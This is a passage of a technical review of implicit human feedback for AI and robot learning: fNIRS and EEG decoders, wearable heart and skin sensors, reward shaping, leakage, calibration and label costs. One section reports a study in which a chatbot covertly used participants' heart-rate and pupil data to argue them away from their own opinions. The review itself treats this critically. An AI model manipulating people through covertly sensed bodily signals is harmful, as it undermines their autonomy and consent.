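Scores for a new person rise above chance when fine-tuning starts, which is also when the training set can first contain near-copies of that person's test data. Assigning each attempt entirely to training or testing would show how much of the improvement is real.

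Choices about the analysis also changed the scores considerably. In an earlier workshop paper, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), one neural network's F1 rose from 72 to 86.3 per cent when the researchers kept only three kinds of feature. The later paper, which also used 25 people and the same device and tasks, reported a two-class average of 67 per cent.

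Effort and hand movement further complicate the active version. A person who steers a spacecraft badly is probably working harder and moving their hands more than someone who steers well, and activity behind the forehead changes with mental effort. Participants rated the active tasks as more demanding on a standard workload questionnaire. They called watching the spacecraft and the bird "boring", which is a problem for a method that would have people watch agents for long periods.

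### Training a robot on recorded blood flow

In July 2026, Santaniello and colleagues trained a simulated arm to find a cube and put it in place, using recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a robot. The dataset contains the robot's situation, action and reward at each moment, along with the person's brain signal. The researchers trained the arm on these recorded steps, without anyone watching it, and used the decoder's output to change how it learned from them.

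The decoder distinguished two classes with an F1 of 0.67 to 0.72, and three classes with an F1 of 0.47 to 0.50. Its training recordings came from the same group of people, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on a new viewer. The earlier F1 for new viewers was about 0.54.

For each recorded step, the program changed a quantity x, which was the reward, the value target or the replay priority, to

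x′ = β(x + c · μ),

where c is the decoder's confidence, μ is the typical size of that quantity for steps in the decoded class, and β is a weight. Suppose that a step has a value target of −8, and that β is 1. If the decoder reports "optimal" with a confidence of 0.7, and optimal steps typically have a value of −3, the new target is −10.1. If it reports "not optimal" with the same confidence, and such steps typically have a value of −10, the target falls to −15. The arm then learns to prefer the first kind of action.

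Changing the value targets worked best, and changing everything at once did about as well. Changing the priorities gave a small but consistent improvement, while changing the reward made almost no difference. The baseline received the same recorded steps without the brain signal, so the extra demonstrations alone can't explain the improvement.

Santaniello and colleagues think value targets worked best because they influence the arm's behaviour most directly. The learning method, hindsight experience replay, may also have contributed. It reuses a failed attempt by treating the place the cube reached as the goal, which requires a new reward for each step. If the program calculated these rewards after adding the brain signal, it would have erased the signal from many of them.

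The brain recordings helped most at the very start of training. They still gave some benefit when the arm was succeeding in 20 per cent of attempts, but did not improve learning after that.

To check that the brain signal caused the gains, the researchers flipped the decoder's labels with increasing probability. The advantage of changing the value targets shrank towards the baseline, which shows that accurate labels are better than inaccurate ones. But flipping half of the labels makes a two-class label random. They report that at this level, performance with the passive and pooled recordings fell to that of the three-class decoder, which still beat the baseline in most conditions with the passive recordings. Some of the gain may therefore come from changing the value targets, whatever the label. A condition with random labels from the start would measure this.

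The main limitation is that the decoder's labels measured how closely each action matched a near-optimal program's choice, not what the viewer thought of it. A robot arm that swings quickly past someone's face may be taking the optimal path, while a slow, careful movement may count as an error even if the viewer prefers it. If, in the milder failure, the arm carries the cube smoothly to the wrong place, a viewer who has lost track of the goal may see nothing wrong.

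A perfect decoder would only reproduce the near-optimal program's evaluations, which the developer already had. The recordings can't show when a viewer disagrees with those evaluations, because calibration treats every disagreement as noise. To count as preference learning, the method would need labels from the viewer, such as a rating after each attempt. The researchers could then test the decoder on the attempts where the viewer's ratings differed from the program's evaluations.

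### Which action caused the response

By the time a person's blood-flow response to a robot's action peaks, the robot has usually taken several more actions. Working out which action to credit or blame is called the credit-assignment problem. Every reinforcement-learning agent faces a version of it because a reward may depend on an action taken much earlier, and a slow sensor adds a second delay.

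Suppose that a robot arm reaches for a cup at 0 seconds, grips it by the rim at 2 seconds, moves its grip to the handle at 4 seconds and lifts the cup at 6 seconds. The viewer dislikes only the grip on the rim. An EEG error response to that grip would end within a second, before the arm did anything else. The blood-flow response would peak at 7 seconds, during the lift. A system that applied the signal to the current action would therefore penalize the lift instead of the grip on the rim.

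It could instead spread the blame over earlier actions, as TAMER does with button presses. The natural weights come from the haemodynamic curve, t⁵e⁻ᵗ.

| Action | Time | Seconds before the peak | Weight relative to the maximum | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the cup | 0 s | 7 | 0.73 | 31% |
| Grip the rim | 2 s | 5 | 1.00 | 43% |
| Move the grip to the handle | 4 s | 3 | 0.57 | 25% |
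| Lift the cup | 6 s | 1 | 0.02 | 1% |

The mistake now gets the largest share of the blame, but more than half still goes to actions that the viewer liked or didn't mind, including the one that corrected the mistake. The agent can fix this only if the actions also occur in other combinations. If it often reaches for a cup without gripping the rim, reaching will get less of the blame over many attempts. But if it always performs the same four actions in the same order, the recordings will separate them poorly, because responses that begin two seconds apart have very similar shapes.

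The Tufts experiments mostly avoided this difficulty because the failures were prolonged, but the delay still makes many of their labels doubtful. If the same curve describes the response and an agent fails continuously from second 10 to second 20, the blood-flow response reaches half its full size about 5.7 seconds after the failure starts. About half of the windows labeled "failing", those that end between seconds 10 and 15, therefore contain blood flow that mostly reflects the time when the agent was still doing well. Pairing each window with the label from five seconds earlier would remove much of the mismatch.

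In the crowdfunding study, each trial took 16 seconds on average and contained one project and one decision, so most of the response to one project had passed before the next description appeared. A similar design for robots would show the viewer a whole attempt, pause, and decode one judgement of all of it. Two such judgements make a pairwise preference between attempts, and the Bradley-Terry model can be applied to the sum of the rewards in each,

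P(attempt 1 over attempt 2) = σ(Σ r₁ − Σ r₂),

which leaves the learning algorithm to discover which actions made the difference. The price is fewer labels. One judgement every 16 seconds gives 225 an hour, whereas a viewer whose EEG is decoded after every move in a maze game, at 1.5 seconds a move, supplies 2,400.

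## Wearable sensors: heart, skin and movement

A session in a scanner or with an fNIRS headband lasts an hour or two, but people wear a watch all day and often all night. A wearable could therefore record how someone reacts to an assistant, a car or a playlist over weeks of ordinary use. Its sensors measure the body instead of the brain. They mostly pick up the activity of the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and blood vessels without conscious effort.

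### Arousal without a direction

The sympathetic branch of this system prepares the body for action. The arousal that comes with it brings sweating, a faster heartbeat, cooler skin and smaller pulses at the fingertip. The parasympathetic branch slows the heart. Its effect rises and falls with every breath, which causes much of the heart-rate variability, the small changes in the time between heartbeats. Heart-rate variability usually drops under stress.

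Suppose an automated car takes a bend at high speed, delighting one passenger and frightening the other. Two seconds later, the skin conductance of both has risen by 0.4 microsiemens (µS), because sweat glands respond only to the sympathetic nervous system, which has become more active in both passengers. The size of the rise shows how strongly each passenger reacted, but not whether they want the car to do it again.

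Heart rate doesn't show this either, and it also rises when someone climbs the stairs or drinks coffee. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) notes that skin conductance, heart activity and pupil size each respond in much the same way to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and a heavy workload.

### From the raw signal to features

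The two passengers' response to the bend sits on top of a slow level that drifts with the temperature of the car and the state of their skin. Software therefore splits the recording y into

y(t) = b(t) + p(t) + e(t),

where b is the slow level, p contains the brief responses and e is noise. According to Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, the average level is usually between 2 and 20 µS, and a brief response takes two to ten seconds to fall halfway back from its peak. Without the split, a decoder could mistake a warm car for a frightening one.

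Most recent studies use a program called cvxEDA for this step. Liu and Ning compared it with two alternatives on five public stress datasets, with 95 people in total, and tested each model on people who were not in its training data. They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Averaged over four kinds of model, the MCC was 0.41 with cvxEDA and 0.35 and 0.30 with the alternatives. Some of the difference arose because the researchers had standardised the recordings, which makes some values negative, and one of the alternatives turns negative slow levels into zeros. Its slow level was zero throughout 60 per cent of the windows.

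A common measure of heart-rate variability, based on the gaps between pulse peaks, is

RMSSD = √[Σ (I_k+1 − I_k)² / (N − 1)],

where I_k is the k-th gap and N is the number of gaps. Gaps of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds give an RMSSD of 54 milliseconds. If the software misses the peak between the first two gaps, it records a single gap of 1,650 milliseconds, and the RMSSD jumps to 609. One missed beat can thus look like a huge change in the person's state.

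*Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Fitbit's Body Response algorithm handles such errors. It removes outlying gaps, and ignores a five-minute window if fewer than 20 per cent of its gaps are valid or if more than ten seconds are missing in one stretch. A classifier uses accelerometer data to detect exercise, and the algorithm drops heart and skin data that exercise has probably distorted. Other filters check for a loose strap and for water on the electrodes, for example after hand-washing.

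Cleaner signals don't always improve the decoder. *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification* (2026) reports this for a balance task in virtual reality. This may be because averaging features over a long window already smooths out many short artefacts.

The last step is to account for the person's baseline. The Fitbit researchers standardised each signal with

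z = (x − m)/s,

where m and s are the wearer's own mean and standard deviation. A heart rate of 85 gives a z of 2 for someone who averages 65 with a standard deviation of 10, and 0 for someone who averages 85. They calculated m and s from a week of wear, so a new user's first day would give the algorithm much less to go on.

The baseline should also come from a similar activity. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) compares older people's skin responses when a robot guides them as they walk with their responses when they walk without it. If someone has two responses a minute while sitting, six while walking alone and eight while walking with the robot, the robot accounts for at most two of the eight, but using sitting as the baseline would make it appear to account for six.

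### A reward learned from drivers' pulses

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018), then at Microsoft Research, turned an autonomic signal into a reward for a driving agent. Four licensed drivers each steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes while wearing a pulse sensor on one finger. When a driver tensed, the pulse became smaller, sometimes before the car hit anything. The researchers scaled each driver's pulse height to between 0 and 1 and trained a neural network to predict it from the camera image. As with synthetic gaze, nobody has to wear a sensor once the network is trained.

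The agent then learned from the combined reward

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃,

where r is the task reward, r̃ is the predicted pulse height and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose that driving fast beside a wall earns a task reward of 0.8 with a predicted pulse height of 0.2, while driving more slowly in the open earns 0.5 with a pulse height of 0.7. The task reward alone favours the fast option. With λ at 0.25, the fast option is worth 0.35 and the slow one 0.65.

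McDuff and Kapoor tried three tasks: keeping up speed, travelling far from the start and reaching a goal. A collision ended the attempt with a reward of −10. Over ten training runs for each setting, agents with a suitable mixture of the task and pulse rewards learned faster than agents with the task reward alone, and λ = 0.25 was among the best values. With much lower values, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. They also tried λ = 1 − 1/N in attempt number N, which starts with the pulse reward alone and quickly phases it out. In the speed task, this led to longer drives before a collision than a constant λ of 0.25.

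To check whether the network had only learned to recognise nearby walls, the researchers replaced its output with a reward that increased with the distance to the wall, and the agent did worse. However, a predicted pulse height is never negative, so every step without a crash adds to the total reward. A constant reward of similar size would have shown how much of the improvement came from this bonus for surviving.

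The network may also have predicted the pulse poorly. On the last quarter of each recording, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, far better than random guesses. But if the random guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18 for the first driver, slightly better than the network's 0.19. The main driving experiments used the network trained on this driver, although McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other drivers' networks. They never tested a network on a driver it had not been trained on.

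Treating arousal as bad makes sense in a maze, where a tense driver is usually close to a crash. It would fail with the delighted passenger, because the car would learn to avoid the bends that this passenger enjoys.

### Adding a direction

Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, took the direction from the person's face. Their robot plays checkers, shows facial expressions on a screen and adjusts the difficulty. A wristband counts brief skin-conductance responses, and a camera classifies the player's expression. The emotional part of the reward is

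E = F · (1 − e⁻ⁿ),

where n is the number of skin responses and F is +1 for a happy face and −1 for an angry one. Two responses give +0.86 with a happy face and −0.86 with an angry one. The full reward is (G + 2E)/3, where G is +1 if the player is losing and −1 if the player is winning. A happy player with two skin responses who is winning therefore earns the robot 0.24, and an angry one who is losing costs it 0.24.

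Five people played, which gave 232 steps of data. Chu and colleagues used this data to compare how accurately six learning algorithms estimated future reward, and most of the algorithms overestimated it. The researchers did not test the trained robot with players, so it is unknown whether players would enjoy its choices more than the random ones it made during data collection.

Facial expressions may also make a bad experience look like a good one. Van Elburg and colleagues put 32 people in a driving simulator and had them turn a knob to report their comfort during the ride. Of the 24 whose faces the software could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. Eight of the other nine showed a "happy" expression, and fear was never the dominant expression. The checkers robot's formula would have assigned a positive reward to a stressful moment in those eight cases.

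The same researchers trained a neural network on skin conductance and the car's motion, and its output correlated well with reported risk. Much of that correlation could come from the motion data, since discomfort rose whenever the car cornered or braked. The rides in which a pedestrian crossed the road are a better test of skin conductance. With the more dynamic driving style, comfort dropped twice as much when a pedestrian crossed, although the car approached the stop in the same way. The car's motion up to that point can't explain the difference, but skin conductance might reflect it.

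On real roads, the choice of sensor depends on practicality as well as accuracy. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, tried EEG, heartbeat, breathing, cameras and voice with passengers of automated vehicles. They concluded that breathing, cameras and voice were reliable and practical, but did not say the same of EEG or heartbeat. The simulator results suggest that cameras may still be a poor guide to fear, even when they record faces reliably.

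Music recommenders can ask for ratings during calibration instead of guessing whether a physiological response is positive or negative. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) lists several that use skin conductance with pulse or heart-rate variability. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people saw a "like" or "dislike" cue, listened to music and rated it from 1 to 9. The researchers used the ratings to estimate what each listener had learned to expect from a cue. If a listener expected a 5 and gave an 8, the music was three points better than expected, and a decoder could learn to predict that signed difference.

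The direction matters less when the bodily state is the goal. *PulseRide* (2025) is a robotic wheelchair that learns to keep its user's exertion within a personal moderate range. Training took 30 attempts in under 20 minutes. The average reward fell after the system prompted people to go faster and recovered when they returned to their usual range, so the reward curve reflects the users' behaviour as well as the wheelchair's learning.

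In other settings, the signal may hardly change. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) found no significant difference in heart rate between its experimental conditions or between phases of the session. Using average heart rate as the reward would have given a robot almost nothing to learn from.

### A chatbot that receives heart rate

Language models can use wearable data without any training, because a developer can put the numbers in the prompt. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each held four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. They wore virtual-reality headsets with a pulse sensor and eye cameras. In half of the conversations, the model received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with instructions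 to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not, a gap of 1.42 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all conversations in which participants had a clear starting opinion, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without. The gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after the researchers told participants about the sensing, but they always did so halfway through, so fatigue or familiarity could also explain the change.

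The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot inferred anyone's state correctly. The conversations without signals also lacked the instructions to infer a state and choose a tone, and these instructions may have changed the style of the replies. With the signals, 68 per cent of replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent without. In a pilot, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both signals and instructions, but in only 15 per cent when it had instructions alone. The signals therefore affected the text, but random numbers might have done the same. A noise control, with the same instructions but another person's heart rate, would test this.

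A developer who trained a chatbot on such data would also have to decide what to reward. The system here used bodily signals to move people away from opinions they had chosen to defend, which is very different from learning what they wanted from the conversation.

### New people, devices and settings

Published accuracies for wearable stress detectors vary widely. On WESAD, a popular laboratory dataset of 15 people, Liu and Ning found results from 66 to 99 per cent. Some of the studies they reviewed used recordings from the same people for both training and testing. Four let test data influence the model in other ways, such as through the choice of features. In an emotion-recognition study they cite, accuracy was 21.6 percentage points lower when the model was tested on new people instead of people in the training data.

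A detector that works on new people may still depend on the laboratory where its data were recorded. Of the datasets Liu and Ning tested, WESAD was the easiest within its own laboratory setting but transferred worst. A model trained on 14 of its 15 people scored an MCC of 0.739 on the person left out, while the same kind of model trained on four other datasets scored 0.197 on WESAD. For AffectiveROAD, which researchers recorded during real driving, the score fell much less, from 0.424 to 0.326.

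Liu and Ning recovered some of this loss by taking a neural network they had trained on the other four datasets and training it further on labelled recordings from the target dataset, leaving out the person they tested. The network's average MCC rose from 0.217 to 0.407, almost the same as for a network trained on the target dataset alone. A developer could therefore adapt a detector to a new setting with labels from some people in that setting, rather than from every user.

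Stress detection results also depend on the device. Amin and Mishra (2025), in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*, measured how well a detector distinguished mental arithmetic from rest. A Garmin sports watch reached an AUC of up to 0.961 on people left out of training, about as good as research devices. The Empatica E4, a research wristband, reached 0.953 in the same kind of test but only 0.723 with a detector the team had trained earlier.

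### A week of ordinary life

The Fitbit study took place outside the laboratory. Forty-five Google employees did a mock job interview and surprise mental arithmetic by video call. They and 42 colleagues also wore a prototype watch for a week and answered five to seven prompts a day about how stressed they had felt. All the researchers worked for Google, which funded the study and sells the watch.

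For the interview data, the researchers labelled a minute as stressful if its signals looked like an arousal response. The detector therefore learned to find that pattern, whether or not the person felt stressed. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 73 per cent on people left out of training. The finished product uses a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which lowered the figure to 66 per cent.

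The study reports 85 per cent accuracy for the week of daily life. But a watch that never reported stress would have been right about 86 per cent of the time, because the published sensitivity and specificity imply that only about 14 per cent of the labelled minutes were stressful. Balanced accuracy was 69 per cent, higher than in the laboratory, but the researchers counted a detection as correct if it came within ten minutes of the reported stress. When they shuffled the detections at random within each day, balanced accuracy was still 63 per cent. With the same threshold, the detector beat chance by 16 percentage points in the laboratory and six in daily life. More than half of the people in the daily-life test had also supplied laboratory data used to train the detector.

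Movement made heart-rate variability unusable in 38.9 per cent of minutes and heart rate in 9.8 per cent. When a signal is unusable, the algorithm switches to a model that needs fewer signals, but the model with only skin conductance and temperature detected just 25 per cent of stressful minutes.

| Study and signals | Left-out people, original setting | Other setting or existing detector | Measure |
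|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Ning, WESAD, skin conductance | 0.739 | 0.197 after training on four other datasets | MCC |
| Liu and Ning, AffectiveROAD, skin conductance | 0.424 | 0.326 after training on four other datasets | MCC |
| Amin and Mishra, Empatica E4, heart-rate variability and skin conductance | 0.953 | 0.723 with an existing detector | AUC |
| Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues, all signals, strict threshold | 66% (chance 50%) | 69% (chance 63%) in daily life | Balanced accuracy |

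### Finding the cause

A watch can record when a reaction happened without recording what caused it. The Fitbit researchers emailed participants a list of the previous day's rises in skin conductance and asked them to label each one as heat or exertion, humidity, stress or unknown. Implicit feedback was supposed to spare people this work. The labels also rely on memory, and "stress" doesn't identify the email, colleague or chatbot answer that caused it.

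In *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring*, Avramidis, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded 31 people in 44 simulated drives with stressful events at controlled times. Because they knew when each event happened, they could separate responses to individual events from gradual changes and compare those responses with how the person steered the car. Outside a simulator, a log of a chatbot's answers would leave out everything else that happened to the user.

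Suppose that every bad answer from a chatbot raises the user's arousal, that 5 per cent of answers are bad, and that arousal rises for other reasons after 14 per cent of the good ones. A watch that detected arousal perfectly would register it after 18 per cent of all answers, and only 27 per cent of those answers would be bad. A better sensor would not raise that share, because the arousal detected after good answers is also real.

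Long recordings could help with this. A developer could switch between two versions of the chatbot at random and compare how often arousal follows each one's answers. Other causes of arousal should affect both versions equally. If none of one version's answers in this example were bad and 5 per cent of the other's were, about 600 answers from each would make the difference in arousal rates twice its standard error. Someone who receives 40 answers a day would produce that much data in a month. The comparison would identify the version that arouses people more without labelling any single answer, but a version could be judged worse because it was funnier.

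## What a usable label costs: calibration, errors and combined sensors

A wristband can collect data for a month at almost no extra cost, but its decoder needs calibration before it can supply labels. Even then, some labels are wrong, and the decoder may need recalibrating when the same person returns another day or someone else wears the sensor. These problems add to the cost of each label, and a button press avoids almost all of them.

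### Why a decoder stops working

A linear EEG decoder multiplies the voltage at each electrode by a weight and adds up the results. A standard way to choose the weights, called Fisher's linear discriminant, is

w = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average recordings for the two classes, such as "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", and C describes how the noise at different electrodes varies together. These quantities describe one head on one day.

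A decoder can fail when the electrode cap moves, even if the person's brain responds exactly as before. Suppose two electrodes pick up the same noise, and satisfaction raises the voltage at the first by 2 µV but doesn't reach the second. The best decoder subtracts the second voltage from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves the 2 µV. If the cap sits a centimetre further back the next day, the same reaction might raise both voltages by 1 µV. The subtraction then cancels the reaction along with the noise, and the decoder performs at chance.

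Switching to a different person changes much more than the position of the cap. The folds of the cortex point in different directions, so the same activity can reach other electrodes or even change sign. The skull may also be thicker. One person may judge an image at a glance while another goes back to check the prompt, so their reactions come at different times.

### New trials, new days and new people

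Researchers can test a decoder on new trials from the calibration session, on a session from another day, or on a person who supplied no calibration data. The last test is the one that matters for a product that must work without being calibrated for each user.

Tao and Chen (2026), in *Do Personal Adapters Carry Over Across Sessions?*, made all three comparisons with 54 people, who imagined moving their left or right hand on two different days. Each day had 100 calibration trials followed by 100 test trials. Two of the five decoders were older methods that learned only from the person's own data. The other three used EEG models pretrained on large datasets. Tao and Chen trained a shared version of each on data from about 40 other people, then fitted a small set of extra parameters to each person. The table shows balanced accuracy on the second day, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

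| Decoder | Calibrated the same day | Calibrated on the first day | No data from this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common spatial patterns (older method) | 69.2% | 65.1% | Not tested |
| Tangent space (older method) | 70.9% | 68.1% | Not tested |
| CBraMod (pretrained) | 71.7% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| REVE (pretrained) | 80.1% | 79.3% | 78.0% |
| LaBraM (pretrained) | 78.4% | 78.0% | 76.4% |

The older methods lost three or four points between the two days. The pretrained models lost less, but CBraMod did no better on the second day with the first day's calibration than with none. Parameters fitted to another person gave results one to three points below those of the shared version.

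Tao and Chen tried to update an old calibration by adding the first 5, 10 or 20 labels from the second day, but accuracy fell in eight of nine cases, by as much as two points. Five labels in a row may all be for the same hand, and would then give the decoder very little information about how the two hands differ.

The losses would probably be larger for preferences. Imagined hand movement changes well-known rhythms over much the same part of the brain in most people, but nobody has found an equally consistent pattern for liking an answer. In the Tufts fNIRS experiments, decoders' accuracy fell to chance on new people, and fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss.

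### Leakage between training and test data

Scores from a single session can be far too high if neighbouring stretches of the recording end up on both sides of the test, as may have happened in the Tufts experiments. Take an agent that plays well for a minute and then badly for a minute. Software cuts the viewer's EEG into one-second windows and puts a random fifth of them in the test set. For a typical test window, the chance that at least one of its two neighbours is in the training set is

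1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

The decoder can then match almost every test window to a neighbouring training window with the same label. This is called leakage, because information about the test answers reaches the decoder through the training data. In real use there are no labelled neighbours, so the accuracy disappears.

Removing overlapping windows does not solve the problem. *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment* (2026) used labelled eight-second windows for calibration, then tried to identify the task in a 64-second recording. Examples from the same participant helped most. The researchers excluded overlapping samples, but the calibration and test data still came from the same recording, and they acknowledge that the model may have benefited from features of the person or recording conditions.

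A safer test uses each recording only for training or only for testing. Tao and Chen's same-day test does this by calibrating on one run and testing on a later one. The cap stays in place between the two runs, but this doesn't give the decoder an unfair advantage, because a real user would also calibrate shortly before use.

### Pretraining on other people's EEG

Hospitals and laboratories have recorded far more EEG than anyone has labelled for a particular task. LaBraM, one of the pretrained models in Tao and Chen's comparison, learns from such recordings without labels. A first program cuts the signal from each electrode into one-second patches and replaces each patch with a code for the typical pattern it most resembles. The main model, the encoder, then receives a recording with half of the patches hidden and has to predict their codes. For each hidden patch i, the loss is

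−log p(cᵢ | visible patches),

where cᵢ is the correct code. To do this well, the encoder has to learn regularities such as how a rhythm continues and how a signal at one electrode relates to signals at others. Researchers who later want to detect errors need labels mainly to connect what the encoder has learned to "error" and "no error".

*LaBraM at Scale* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and Microsoft Research Asia, extended this to ten encoders with 5.8 million to 1.97 billion parameters, pretrained on three collections containing 25,067 to 79,910 hours of EEG. The researchers then trained the encoders on 23 labelled tasks, with at most 40 windows per person and class, and tested them mostly on other people. Without pretraining, the smallest encoder averaged 44.7 per cent. Pretraining raised this to between 52.9 and 55.3 per cent, depending on the collection.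 Some of the test data may also have been in the pretraining collections, but the gain was still about ten points on the 12 tasks with no known overlap.

More hours of data did not always help. A tenth of the second collection, about 5,000 hours from a pool of 521 datasets, gave better results than all 25,067 hours of the first, which came from nine datasets. A developer who wants a decoder for many kinds of headset and user may therefore benefit more from varied data than from additional hours.

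Atom-L, an encoder with 46 million parameters, had the highest average, 59.05 per cent. The researchers took that figure from the point in training at which the model scored best on these same tasks, and by the end of training its average had fallen to 57.07 per cent. They also used test results from one split of the data to choose settings, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. Scores varied widely between tasks.

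| Task | Chance | Atom-L at its best average |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of clinical recordings, two classes | 50% | 84.7% |
| Error response while watching a machine, two classes | 50% | 67.1% |
| Emotion, three classes | 33% | 56.2% |
| Emotion, four classes | 25% | 28.8% |
| Emotion, nine classes | 11% | 47.8% |

The emotion tasks are closest to preference, and their results range from barely above chance to more than four times chance. The error-response figure is also unreliable, because that dataset has only six people, so each test used only one person. The same encoder also scored 57 per cent at the end of training.

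These results do not show how much calibration time a new user would save, because most people tested supplied no calibration data. Tao and Chen give better evidence. In one dataset with only 22 calibration trials per person, the older methods reached 61 and 65 per cent, while the shared versions of the three pretrained models reached 81 to 85 per cent with no data from the person tested. However, the shared versions had also learned from the labelled recordings of about 170 other people, so the gain cannot be credited to pretraining alone. The advantage mostly disappeared in a dataset with 100 to 120 calibration trials per person, where the older methods scored 65 and 66 per cent and the shared versions 61 to 70 per cent.

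Tao and Chen found that personal calibration still added 1.5 to 5.4 points within a session. Calibration needs relatively few labels because most of the model stays fixed. They fitted 153,600 parameters per person for LaBraM. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) describes a method that adapts a model to a new person or task by training 0.1 per cent of its parameters.

Plotting accuracy against the number of calibration labels would measure the saving directly. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Calibration-Free c-VEP BCIs* (2026) describes such a design for EEG responses to flickering targets, with no calibration, increasing amounts of calibration, and training on the person's data alone. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), the testing framework that *LaBraM at Scale* follows, includes a related test that gives the model only 2 to 30 per cent of the labelled examples. Preference researchers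 could use either design.

### Can a general model read EEG?

Developers probably can't yet avoid calibration by giving the recording to an ordinary chatbot and asking whether the person was satisfied. *EEGProbe* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which process both images and text, on 620 questions about EEG. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 41.63 per cent, and the average was 33.88 per cent.

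Two of the tasks are especially relevant to preference. When the models had to choose which of four emotions matched a recording, they averaged 26 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. When they had to detect a brain response to an event, they averaged 50.7 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Six of the models scored exactly 50 per cent on the event task, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if half the recordings contained the response. When the models had to match EEG to the image, text, sound or video that produced it, again with four options, the averages were between 23 and 27 per cent.

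GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher, at 81 and 75 per cent, when it had to describe frequency bands or brain regions in its own words. The model evidently contains a good deal of information about EEG, but that information did not help it infer what someone had seen or felt.

The way Zhu and colleagues built the test may have lowered the scores. They removed every question that any of four language models answered correctly without the EEG. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, so the models' usual guesses are wrong on the questions that remain. A model that ignored the EEG might score below 25 per cent. The models also received the recordings as long lists of numbers, with their reasoning modes switched off. Software to filter and plot the signal might help them.

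*LaBraM at Scale* paired language models with specialised EEG encoders and trained the connection between them. The best combination averaged 50.5 per cent across 23 tasks. Each of the ten encoders worked best with a language model of eight billion parameters or fewer, although the study also tested models four times that size. A larger language model does not seem to make up for a weak encoder when reading EEG.

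### How many more labels errors require

Give each label a value of +1 if it favours answer B and −1 if it favours A, and let m be the average value when all the labels are correct. If a decoder flips each label with probability ε, the average becomes

(1 − ε)m + ε(−m) = (1 − 2ε)m.

The random scatter in an average of N labels is about 1/√N, as long as opinion is fairly evenly divided. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore (1 − 2ε)m√N, and to keep it the same as with correct labels, a developer has to multiply N by

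1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Error rate | Labels needed for each correct label |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

The factor is 2.7 at the 80.68 per cent accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported for satisfaction with images. It rises very steeply as accuracy falls towards chance, so an improvement from 55 to 60 per cent accuracy saves far more labels than one from 80 to 85 per cent.

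The rule assumes that errors are random and equally common in both directions. It also underestimates how many labels are needed when people mostly agree. If 80 per cent of correct labels favour B, the correct labels vary less, so matching their precision with labels that have a 20 per cent error rate takes 3.8 times as many, rather than the 2.8 times the rule predicts.

Button presses contain errors too, but these largely cancel out when button presses are compared with decoded labels. Developers usually measure a decoder's accuracy against the person's own presses. If the errors in those presses are unrelated to the decoder's errors, they reduce the value of both kinds of label by the same factor.

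### The price of an EEG label

This comparison covers a two-hour session in which a person judges whether images or short answers are satisfying. The EEG system costs $105 an hour, the rate at the University of Georgia. All the other figures are assumptions. The participant earns $20 an hour and an assistant earns $35. One assistant can supervise ten people pressing buttons, but only one person wearing an EEG cap. Each judgement takes 12 seconds, and pressing the button adds one second.

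| | EEG | Button press |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and instructions | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Calibration | 30 minutes | None |
| Judgements in the remaining time | 300 | 530 |
| Discarded | 15% | 2% |
| Usable labels | 255 | 519 |
| Error rate | 20% | 0% (the standard of comparison) |
| Equivalent number of correct labels | 92 | 519 |
| Cost of the session | $320 | $47 |
| Cost per equivalent correct label | $3.49 | $0.09 |

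The EEG label costs almost 40 times as much. With a 30 per cent error rate it would cost $7.84. But even a perfect decoder would lower the cost only to $1.25, because most of it comes from the equipment, the assistant and the hour of the session that produces no decoded labels. A pretrained decoder that needed no calibration and kept its 80 per cent accuracy would lower the cost to $2.32.

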